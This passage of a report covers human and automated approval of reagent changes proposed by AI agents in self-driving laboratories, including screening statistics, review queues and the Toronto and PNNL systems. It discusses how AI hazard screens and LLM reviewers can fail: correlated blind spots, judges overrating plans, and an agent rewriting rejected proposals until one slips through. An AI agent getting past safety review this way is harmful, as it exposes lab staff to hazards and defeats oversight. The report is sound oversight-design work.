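The paper reports an average drop of 32.0% between the two tests. In the detailed results, the average across the 26 models listed fell from about 71 to 39, so the reported drop is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 45%. The best model on the open questions, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7, while trained people scored 87.3. In the more dangerous scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people.

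Some of these failures occurred because the models tended to overlook transparent glassware in the pictures, a problem that a reviewer reading a written recipe would not have. But the gap between the two tests is still relevant to any laboratory choosing a model, because a model that scores well on a multiple-choice safety exam may not be as good at finding hazards unprompted.

Results from both benchmarks suggest that models are better at raising possible hazards than at judging how serious they are. A laboratory with three levels of review could therefore let a language model move a proposal up a level but never down, so that the worst result of a mistake by the model would be an unnecessary review.

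### What a 90% accurate screen would catch

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when dangerous changes are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, 10 of which are hazardous, and the screen flags 90% of the hazardous changes (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag 9 hazardous changes and 99 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
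|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The screen catches nine of the ten hazardous changes, but it also raises 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 is real. After dismissing many false alarms, a chemist may check the real ones less carefully.

The screen is still useful because one in 100 changes is hazardous before screening, compared with one in 892 of those that pass. Whether that is low enough depends on what a missed change could do. A laboratory might accept the risk of a spoiled reaction in a 0.2-millilitre well but not of a burst vial, so the fixed limits on gas, heat and amount should apply to every change, including those the screen passes.

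Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10, and about half of the alarms would then be real. But a screen that flags fewer harmless changes usually flags fewer hazardous ones too. If the sensitivity fell to 70%, the screen would miss three hazardous changes instead of one.

The 90% figures are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them for language models reviewing changes of reagent. A laboratory can estimate its own figures by having chemists add hazards to some old proposals, then running both the altered and unaltered proposals through the screen. Thirty hazardous cases would be a reasonable start, although if the screen caught all 30, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. Famous accidents make poor test cases, because a language model was probably trained on the investigation reports. It might recognise the Synthron accident but miss the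 same mistake with different chemicals.

### When similar models propose and review

A second screen helps catch hazardous changes only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are hazardous, and two screens each miss 10% of the hazardous changes and flag 10% of the harmless ones. A change goes to a chemist if either screen flags it. If the screens' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of the hazardous changes, or an average of 0.1 of the 10. If the second misses everything that the first does, they will still miss an average of one. Unrelated mistakes also lead to more false alarms, about 188 in total compared with 99 from one screen.

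Two copies of the same language model are likely to miss the same hazards. An agent may propose sodium hydride in DMF because it has learned from many successful procedures, and a copy acting as reviewer has learned from the same ones. The copy may still find the problem, since asking what could go wrong can bring up warnings that asking for a better yield does not. But the laboratory shouldn't count the copy's approval as a second opinion.

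Using another company's model may help less than it seems to, because developers train on much of the same public text. Wu and colleagues checked for one kind of bias by having a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 each grade answers written by two other Qwen models. The two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well, which is some evidence against favouritism within a family of models. However, the graders could compare each answer with an expert's, whereas the reviewer of a new reagent has no expert answer to use. The test is therefore little help in judging whether two models would miss the same hazards.

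Sun and colleagues got less encouraging results. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each plan was feasible and safe, and separately measured how often the plans matched those written by experts.

| Who wrote the plans | GPT-4o's score | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 84.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 32.9 |

GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans almost the same score as people's plans, although GPT-5.2's matched the experts' plans far less often. Some plans may have been safe without matching, but probably too few to explain gaps this large. GPT-4o also scored plans from other companies' models too highly, so the problem is not limited to plans from OpenAI's models.

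Using different methods and different information is a better way to make the review independent. A compatibility table, a pressure calculation and a heat test can all be wrong, but their errors have little to do with the text a language model was trained on. If a model acts as reviewer, it should be given both recipes but not the agent's argument for the change. Otherwise it may follow that argument to the same conclusion.

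The software also has to prevent repeated attempts. Suppose a screen has a 10% chance of missing a certain hazard each time it reads a proposal, and the agent rewrites the proposal after every rejection. The chance that at least one of seven versions gets through is:

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because rewriting a rejected proposal is a normal way to improve it. A rejection should therefore apply to the recipe, so that the same chemicals under the same conditions stay blocked however the agent describes them.

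### How a machine's draft can narrow a human review

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that having a person check the model's worksheet can make the analysis worse than if the person had worked alone. Someone who starts from a machine's list tends to think in its categories and spends most of the time checking what is on it. They may also doubt any hazard the machine did not mention, and managers may cut the time for the review because the draft arrived so quickly.

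Siddique turns this argument into a model with assumed numbers. A person working alone finds 85% of the safety issues, and the AI finds 65%. The four effects reduce the person's ability to find anything new to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10% of normal. The reviewer then finds only about 9% of the issues that the AI missed, and the two together find:

65% + 35% × 9% ≈ 68%

The model gives different results for other ways of working:

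| Way of working | Issues found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes a draft and one person reviews it | 68% |
| People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| One person works alone | 85% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique states that these figures are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The closest experiment the paper cites involved 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. This shows that AI assistance can make skilled people's work worse, but not how much worse it would make a chemist's hazard review.

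Some of the results also depend heavily on the assumptions. The 88% is for three people, so it isn't a fair comparison with one person working alone. Nearly all of the missing 12% comes from an assumed figure for blind spots that the people and the AI share. The 90% assumes that the person's first list is as good as it would be without AI. Siddique expects some time pressure even in that arrangement, but leaves it out of the calculation. If time pressure reduced the person's ability to 85% of normal, the result would fall to about 81%, which is worse than working alone.

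The calculation for the first arrangement also contains a mistake. Siddique says an AI would need to find 74% of the issues by itself before its draft stopped making the result worse, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%, which is almost as good as the person. The figure is this high because the paper assumes a reviewer who adds too little to make up for a weak draft.

The argument is still plausible without the numbers. At Synthron, the managers' question about the solvents narrowed the chemist's review. A machine's draft that listed ten hazards of the solvent but no hazards of the extra monomer could have narrowed it in much the same way.

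The remedy takes so little time that it is worth using before anyone has measured the effect. In a ten-minute review, the chemist could spend the first few minutes listing hazards from the two recipes alone before reading the model's list. The software can enforce this order by hiding the model's list until the chemist has saved their own.

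## Approving changes at the pace of the experiments

Even ten-minute reviews could take up a lot of time if an agent needs many of them. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many experiments the laboratory runs each day, what share fall outside the approved limits, and how long each review takes. Published figures cover the number of experiments and the length of formal hazard studies, but nobody seems to have published the share of experiments that needs review or how long an ordinary change approval takes.

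### How fast robots and review teams work

*Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* lists five self-driving laboratories that each handle roughly 50 to 200 experiments or samples a day. One of them, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool, runs about 100. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments its customers submit as code, gives an example of 46,620 analytical samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory (*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*). The larger figure is about 128 a day, though many of those samples may come from the same reaction.

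Figures like these may come from an unusually good day. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* recommends reporting how long a platform has run, with and without human help, separately from how long it could run in theory. A laboratory should use the demonstrated figures to work out how many reviewers it needs.

Formal hazard studies are much slower. The table gives estimates from DOE, which date from 1992.

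| Study | Preparation | Meetings | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, simple system | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | 4–8 hours |
| HAZOP, simple system | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days |
| HAZOP, complex process | 2–4 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |

DOE says the main limitation of HAZOP is the time it takes, and advises teams to meet for no more than three days in a row because the sessions are tiring. The consultancy The Petro Solutions gives a rule of thumb of one or two steps of a batch procedure a day, with about six hours of meetings. At that rate, the six-step recipe in the sodium hydride case would take three to six days, during which a robot running 200 experiments a day could complete 600 to 1,200.

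These estimates are for industrial plants. Four people who know the robot could probably study a recipe in a vial within a day, especially if they only had to reopen part of an earlier study. But a laboratory can't hold a level 3 review every day. It should do most of its team reviews before a campaign starts, and expect any that come up later to delay the affected line of work by days.

### Twenty reviews a day

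The level 2 reviews, in which a single chemist decides, are the ones that could form a queue. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day and 10% of them fall outside the approved limits. Each of those 20 takes a chemist 45 minutes, including the time to check the hazard data and record the decision. Two chemists work on nothing else for eight hours:

20 × 0.75 hours = 15 hours of work, out of 16 hours available

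This looks like enough, and it would be if proposals arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 45 minutes. In practice, several may arrive together and some will take much longer than others. For two reviewers with random arrivals and random review times, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts, where u is the fraction of the time that the reviewers are busy:

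average wait = review time × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

Here u is 15 ÷ 16, or about 0.94, so the average wait is:

0.75 × 0.879 ÷ 0.121 ≈ 5.4 working hours

About 14 proposals would be waiting at any time. The wait is long because the reviewers have only one spare hour a day between them. When no proposals are waiting, their reviewing time goes unused, and they can't recover it when five arrive at once. The next table shows how sensitive the result is.

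| Change to the example | Work per day | Reviewer-hours available | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 hours | 16 | 5.4 hours |
| 11% of proposals fall outside the limits | 16.5 hours | 16 | Grows every day |
| 5% of proposals fall outside the limits | 7.5 hours | 16 | 13 minutes |
| Each review takes 30 minutes | 10 hours | 16 | 19 minutes |
| The laboratory adds a third reviewer | 15 hours | 24 | 15 minutes |

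A third reviewer would cut the average wait from most of a working day to a quarter of an hour. With two reviewers, if just two more proposals a day needed review, the backlog would never clear. A laboratory should therefore leave its reviewers plenty of spare time. If two reviewers are busy two-thirds of the time, the average wait is slightly shorter than the review itself.

The formula assumes that proposals arrive only during working hours. If the robot runs around the clock, about 13 of the 20 proposals will arrive while the reviewers are away, leaving them with nearly ten hours of work at the start of the day.

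These inputs are all guesses, and they may be too pessimistic. If most reviews took ten minutes, 20 of them would take just over three hours and there would hardly be a queue. Campaigns can also be short. Kumar and colleagues mention Flex-Cat, a system that ran 680 catalysis experiments in three campaigns, or about 227 in each. At 10%, a campaign of that size would need about 23 reviews. Still, few laboratories could spare two chemists to review one robot's proposals full time, so ways to reduce the work are worth looking for.

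### Approving a class of changes

One way is to review similar proposals together. Suppose the 20 proposals fall into four classes of five, and a chemist needs 90 minutes for each class:

4 × 1.5 hours = 6 hours of work

This saves nine of the 15 hours. The saving depends on the size of the classes, since a class of two takes as long as two separate reviews. A laboratory can also review a class before the campaign, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

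US government guidance is compatible with this approach. DOE (2004) allows its contractors to grade both the method of review and the authorisation procedure, and says that an appropriate review of a change request form may be enough for simple chemical processes. It does not cover the hard part of choosing the classes.

Suppose a chemist groups five mild bases that do the same job and have similar names: lithium, sodium and caesium carbonate, and sodium and potassium bicarbonate. To save time, the chemist studies caesium carbonate as the representative of the group and correctly concludes that it gives off no gas during the reaction. But a bicarbonate turns into water and carbon dioxide when it takes up a hydrogen ion. Ten millimoles of either bicarbonate could therefore produce almost as much pressure in the sealed vial as the sodium hydride would have, which would be dangerous.

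A class should therefore consist of chemicals that behave alike in the ways that affect safety, and the approval should name each member. The chemist can't always rely on studying only the most hazardous member, because different members may be the most hazardous in different ways. Among common ether solvents, for example, diethyl ether has the highest vapour pressure in a heated vial, but diisopropyl ether forms explosive peroxides more readily in storage.

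Combinations are a bigger problem. Suppose the four classes cover the base, the solvent, the catalyst and an additive, with five new options for each. Including the originals, the agent has six choices for each ingredient:

6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 recipes

The chemists have considered only 21 of these, the original recipe and the 20 that change one ingredient. One class might allow sodium hydride because it is acceptable in the original solvent, and another might allow DMF because it is acceptable with carbonate. An agent could then use both under valid approvals, even though the chemists have not considered them together.

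Under the simplest rule, a class approval covers one substitution at a time, and the rest of the recipe stays as the chemists reviewed it. To make two substitutions together, the agent has to submit a new proposal. This rule will stop some harmless experiments, but software can enforce it by counting the differences from the reviewed recipe.

A mistake in approving a class also affects many more experiments than a mistake in approving one proposal. The laboratory could limit the damage by running each member of the class once at the smallest scale and checking the temperature and pressure before releasing that member for general use.

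### Working while a proposal waits

An agent doesn't have to stop while a chemist considers its proposal. The laboratory can set up this sequence:

1. The agent submits a complete recipe, including the quench and the waste.
2. Software compares the recipe with the approved limits and the triggers.
3. If the recipe is inside the limits, the robot runs it.
4. If it is outside, the software puts it in the queue for the right level of review, and the agent continues with experiments that are inside the limits.
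5. A reviewer approves, amends or rejects the proposal, and the software updates the limits and informs the agent.

Planning software already has to wait for slow measurements, and it could treat a pending approval the same way. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements take seconds while others, such as tests of long-term stability, take years. The software may therefore have to propose several rounds of experiments before it receives any results.

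An agent often proposes a new reagent because no promising experiments remain within the limits. In the sodium hydride case, the yield had already stopped rising, so another 50 runs with carbonate might achieve little. The robot could instead repeat the best run to see how much the yield varies, carry out control experiments or switch to another approved campaign. If none of these is worthwhile, it should stand idle, because running experiments only to keep it busy would use up chemicals and create more waste.

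Limiting how many proposals an agent can have waiting for review would also help. With a limit of five, for example, the agent would have to withdraw one before adding a sixth. This makes the agent choose the changes it expects to be most useful, and it saves reviewers from spending 45 minutes on an idea that later results have made pointless.

### The Toronto campaign

The campaign that Liu and colleagues reported in November 2026 shows how much an agent can do with a single approval. A researcher at the University of Toronto supplied the requirements, and the agent used them to draft the limits. The software displayed the limits on an approval card, which the researcher could approve or deny as a whole. A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act at all.

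During the campaign, the agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |

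All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Most prevented wasted work or conflicts over the instrument, and none involved an unapproved method or too many injections. The refusal in the last row is the closest to a change review. When the software blocked that injection, the agent posted its request in the project's shared chat room and left the decision to the researcher. A proposal for a new reagent could wait for the researcher's decision in the same way.

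Later in the campaign, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. It was measuring samples that already existed, and experimental chemists had reviewed its proposed set of oxidants before anyone prepared them. During the run, the agent could choose which well to measure next but could not introduce a reagent. A poor choice of well would have wasted a tiny amount of sample and some instrument time, whereas a poor choice of reagent could injure someone. The campaign is therefore good evidence that one approval can cover a long period of routine measurement, but only indirect evidence about changes to the chemistry.

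Liu and colleagues report that nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn. They also have not tested a campaign that pauses under some condition until a person decides whether to continue, as an unapproved reagent would require. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

The method of counting injections would also need to change for chemistry. Twelve injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. Eleven were single injections before the approval, and one was a blank run with solvent. This did no harm, but a laboratory that limits how much hazardous waste an agent may produce has to include waste from trial runs in the total, because it goes into the same bottle.

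### Amending the limits

The only change to the Toronto limits, from 20 injections to 30, skipped the approval step and went straight into the campaign record because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The campaign used 20 injections, so the increase wasn't needed.

The automatic checks kept working, but they enforced whatever number was in the record. Someone who can edit the record can therefore authorise any limit. Approving a new card would probably have been inconvenient too, because the software did not allow a second set of limits alongside the old one for the same experiment.

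Raising a limit can also change how an agent behaves. Liu and colleagues later used stored data to replay the campaign with different injection limits. When the agent had fewer injections than wells, it typically measured the best reaction at about its seventh injection. When it had enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction at its 21st injection. They ran the 28-injection version only once, so this result may not be typical. Similarly, an agent with a larger allowance of a hazardous reagent might use it throughout a screen instead of saving it for the most promising runs, as it might with a smaller allowance.

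For these reasons, a system needs a way to amend limits during a campaign. The amendment form should show the old and new values side by side, with the reason and the requester's name. The software should apply the same triggers to a researcher's amendment as to an agent's proposal. An amendment allowing ten more injections would need only a click from someone with authority, while one allowing a new base and solvent would go to a chemist or a team. Each approved amendment should create a new version of the limits, and nobody, including the people who maintain the database, should be able to edit the record directly.

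Approval has to be quick for small changes, or people will look for another way to make them. Anyone in the laboratory should be able to tighten a limit at once, for example after noticing a strange smell, but loosening it again should require a signature. The software should check the limits both when the agent submits an experiment and when the experiment starts, because the limits may change while it is in the queue.

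### Who may sign

In a plant, according to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, reviewers are normally independent of the person requesting the change, and they may authorise, amend or reject it. Often someone outside the review team then gives the final approval. Under OSHA's detailed guidelines, the procedure should also specify what qualifications reviewers need.

When an agent proposes a change, the person who set its goal should also count as a requester, because that person may want the result as much as anyone. The table shows one possible way to arrange the three levels of review.

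| Change | Who reviews it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Software | Nobody for each run, but the person who approved the limits remains responsible for them |
| Level 2 | A chemist who did not set up the agent | The same chemist |
| Level 3 | A team | The head of the laboratory or a safety officer, from outside the team |

If a small group's only chemist with the right experience also runs the agent, the group could exchange reviews with a neighbouring laboratory. Every level also needs a deputy. In the queue example, if one of the two reviewers were on holiday, the other would receive 15 hours of work each day and have eight hours to do it.

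AutoLabs, a system at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), offers some evidence on why qualifications matter. It turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a laboratory robot. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system's listed safeguards include human review before execution. Results improved significantly when an expert systems engineer worked with AutoLabs. But when people without that expertise answered its questions, the instructions were less accurate than when it continued without their input.

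Even the expert missed some errors, such as omitted stir commands and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. The tests measured whether the instructions were correct, not whether the experiments were hazardous, but incorrect instructions can create hazards. A missing stir command, for example, would let sodium hydride settle at the bottom of a vessel. A chemist who approves the recipe may know nothing about the robot's commands, so someone or something else has to check them.

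### From approval to the first run

This second check is the laboratory's pre-startup safety review. Software can do much of it by comparing the robot's final instructions with the approved recipe line by line, and would detect a missing stir command more reliably than a tired engineer. A technician still has to confirm what the software can't check, such as whether the right grade of chemical is in the right position and whether the vent is clear.

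All automatic corrections should be complete before a person reviews the instructions, and any later edit should cancel the approval. AutoLabs, for example, corrects its own instructions before sending them to the robot. Rock-Torcivia reports that when AutoLabs does this without a checklist, it finds more errors in the amounts of chemicals but sometimes adds unnecessary steps, such as an extra addition of water. The extra water might be harmless in a calibration sample, but it would release hydrogen if added to sodium hydride.

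The laboratory also has to update its documents. OSHA's guidelines call for up-to-date process safety information before a changed process starts up. If that isn't possible, a plant may use temporary records, such as hand-marked drawings, for a limited period, and the guidelines give 90 days as an example. An agent could finish its whole campaign in that time, so the approved limits should be up to date before the first run.

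Approvals should expire as well. Mosaic's *Appendix A Definitions*, one company's rules for changes, allows a temporary change to stay in place for up to six months unless it is extended. After that, staff must restore the original condition or request a permanent change. An agent's approval would end much sooner, when the campaign ends or after a set number of runs. Software can then remove sodium hydride from the limits, but it can't return the jar to the store, replace the waste bottle or refit the equipment for the carbonate reaction. Someone should confirm that these steps are done before the next campaign begins.

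As for records, the law asks for surprisingly little. According to DOE, the PSM standard requires only a written procedure and updated safety information and operating instructions, though DOE recommends a change request form as a practical matter. OSHA's guidelines suggest keeping the material that reviewers used for a set period, such as one to five years. For an agent, this should include:

- the full proposal and the recipe it was compared with
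- the version of the limits, the language model and its instructions
- the hazards that the reviewer listed, the decision and the reviewer's name
- the runs that relied on the approval.

The agent should not be able to alter any of this. Liu and colleagues' agent could not delete records or change the history of its own actions. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* can also reconstruct each run for a scientist, matching the robot's code with video and the history of each well. A reviewer could use these reconstructions to see whether a newly approved reagent behaved as expected in its first few runs.

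### Working systems and proposals

The Toronto and PNNL systems have both controlled real equipment, although the PNNL robot fully carried out only two of its five test experiments. *Safe-SDL* goes further than either, but most of what it describes is only proposed. Its main proposal would put every operation through six stages. The agent makes a request, and the system reserves the equipment and reads the sensors. It then simulates the operation, tests the result against the safety limits, carries out the operation and confirms that the outcome matches the plan. A failure in testing or execution would stop the operation.

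Reserving the equipment would help with approvals, because nothing else could change the robot's setup between the last check and the run. The simulation is harder to achieve because it requires data on how much heat the reaction gives off and how fast, and those data may not exist for a new reagent. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that a new reaction may need conservative assumptions until someone has studied it.

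*Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, the system rejects the plan, and the agent changes it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention, but it names neither the reaction nor the laboratory and leaves deployment results to future versions, so the example is best read as an illustration of how the stages should work.

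| | Toronto | PNNL | *Safe-SDL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | A campaign on a real instrument | Tests with a real robot | A proposed framework |
| Human approval | Once for each campaign | Before execution | Depends on the level of autonomy |
| Automatic checks | Wells, method, number of injections, state of the instrument | Units, amounts, timing, limits of the robot | Safety limits, tested in simulation |
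| Check for chemical hazards | None | None among the listed safeguards | Proposed |

*Safe-SDL* also proposes six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1 a person approves every step, and at level 3 the agent works alone within set limits while a person stands by. A system could move from level 2 to level 3 after operating without incidents, typically for hundreds of successful runs, and would move back down automatically after an incident.

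A few hundred clean runs are weak evidence for moving up, though moving down after an incident is sensible. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of about 1%, which would mean two incidents a day at 200 experiments a day. Runs with approved chemicals also reveal very little about chemicals the agent hasn't used. A good record might justify fewer checks on routine work, but a reviewer should still check any unfamiliar reagent.

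None of these three sources reports a case in which an agent proposed a new reagent in the middle of a campaign, waited for a person to approve it, and then used it. A laboratory could rehearse this with a harmless change, such as replacing potassium carbonate with sodium carbonate. It could time the review, observe what the agent does while waiting, and check that the new limits reach the robot's software. A few rehearsals would give the laboratory a measured review time to replace the 45 minutes assumed here.
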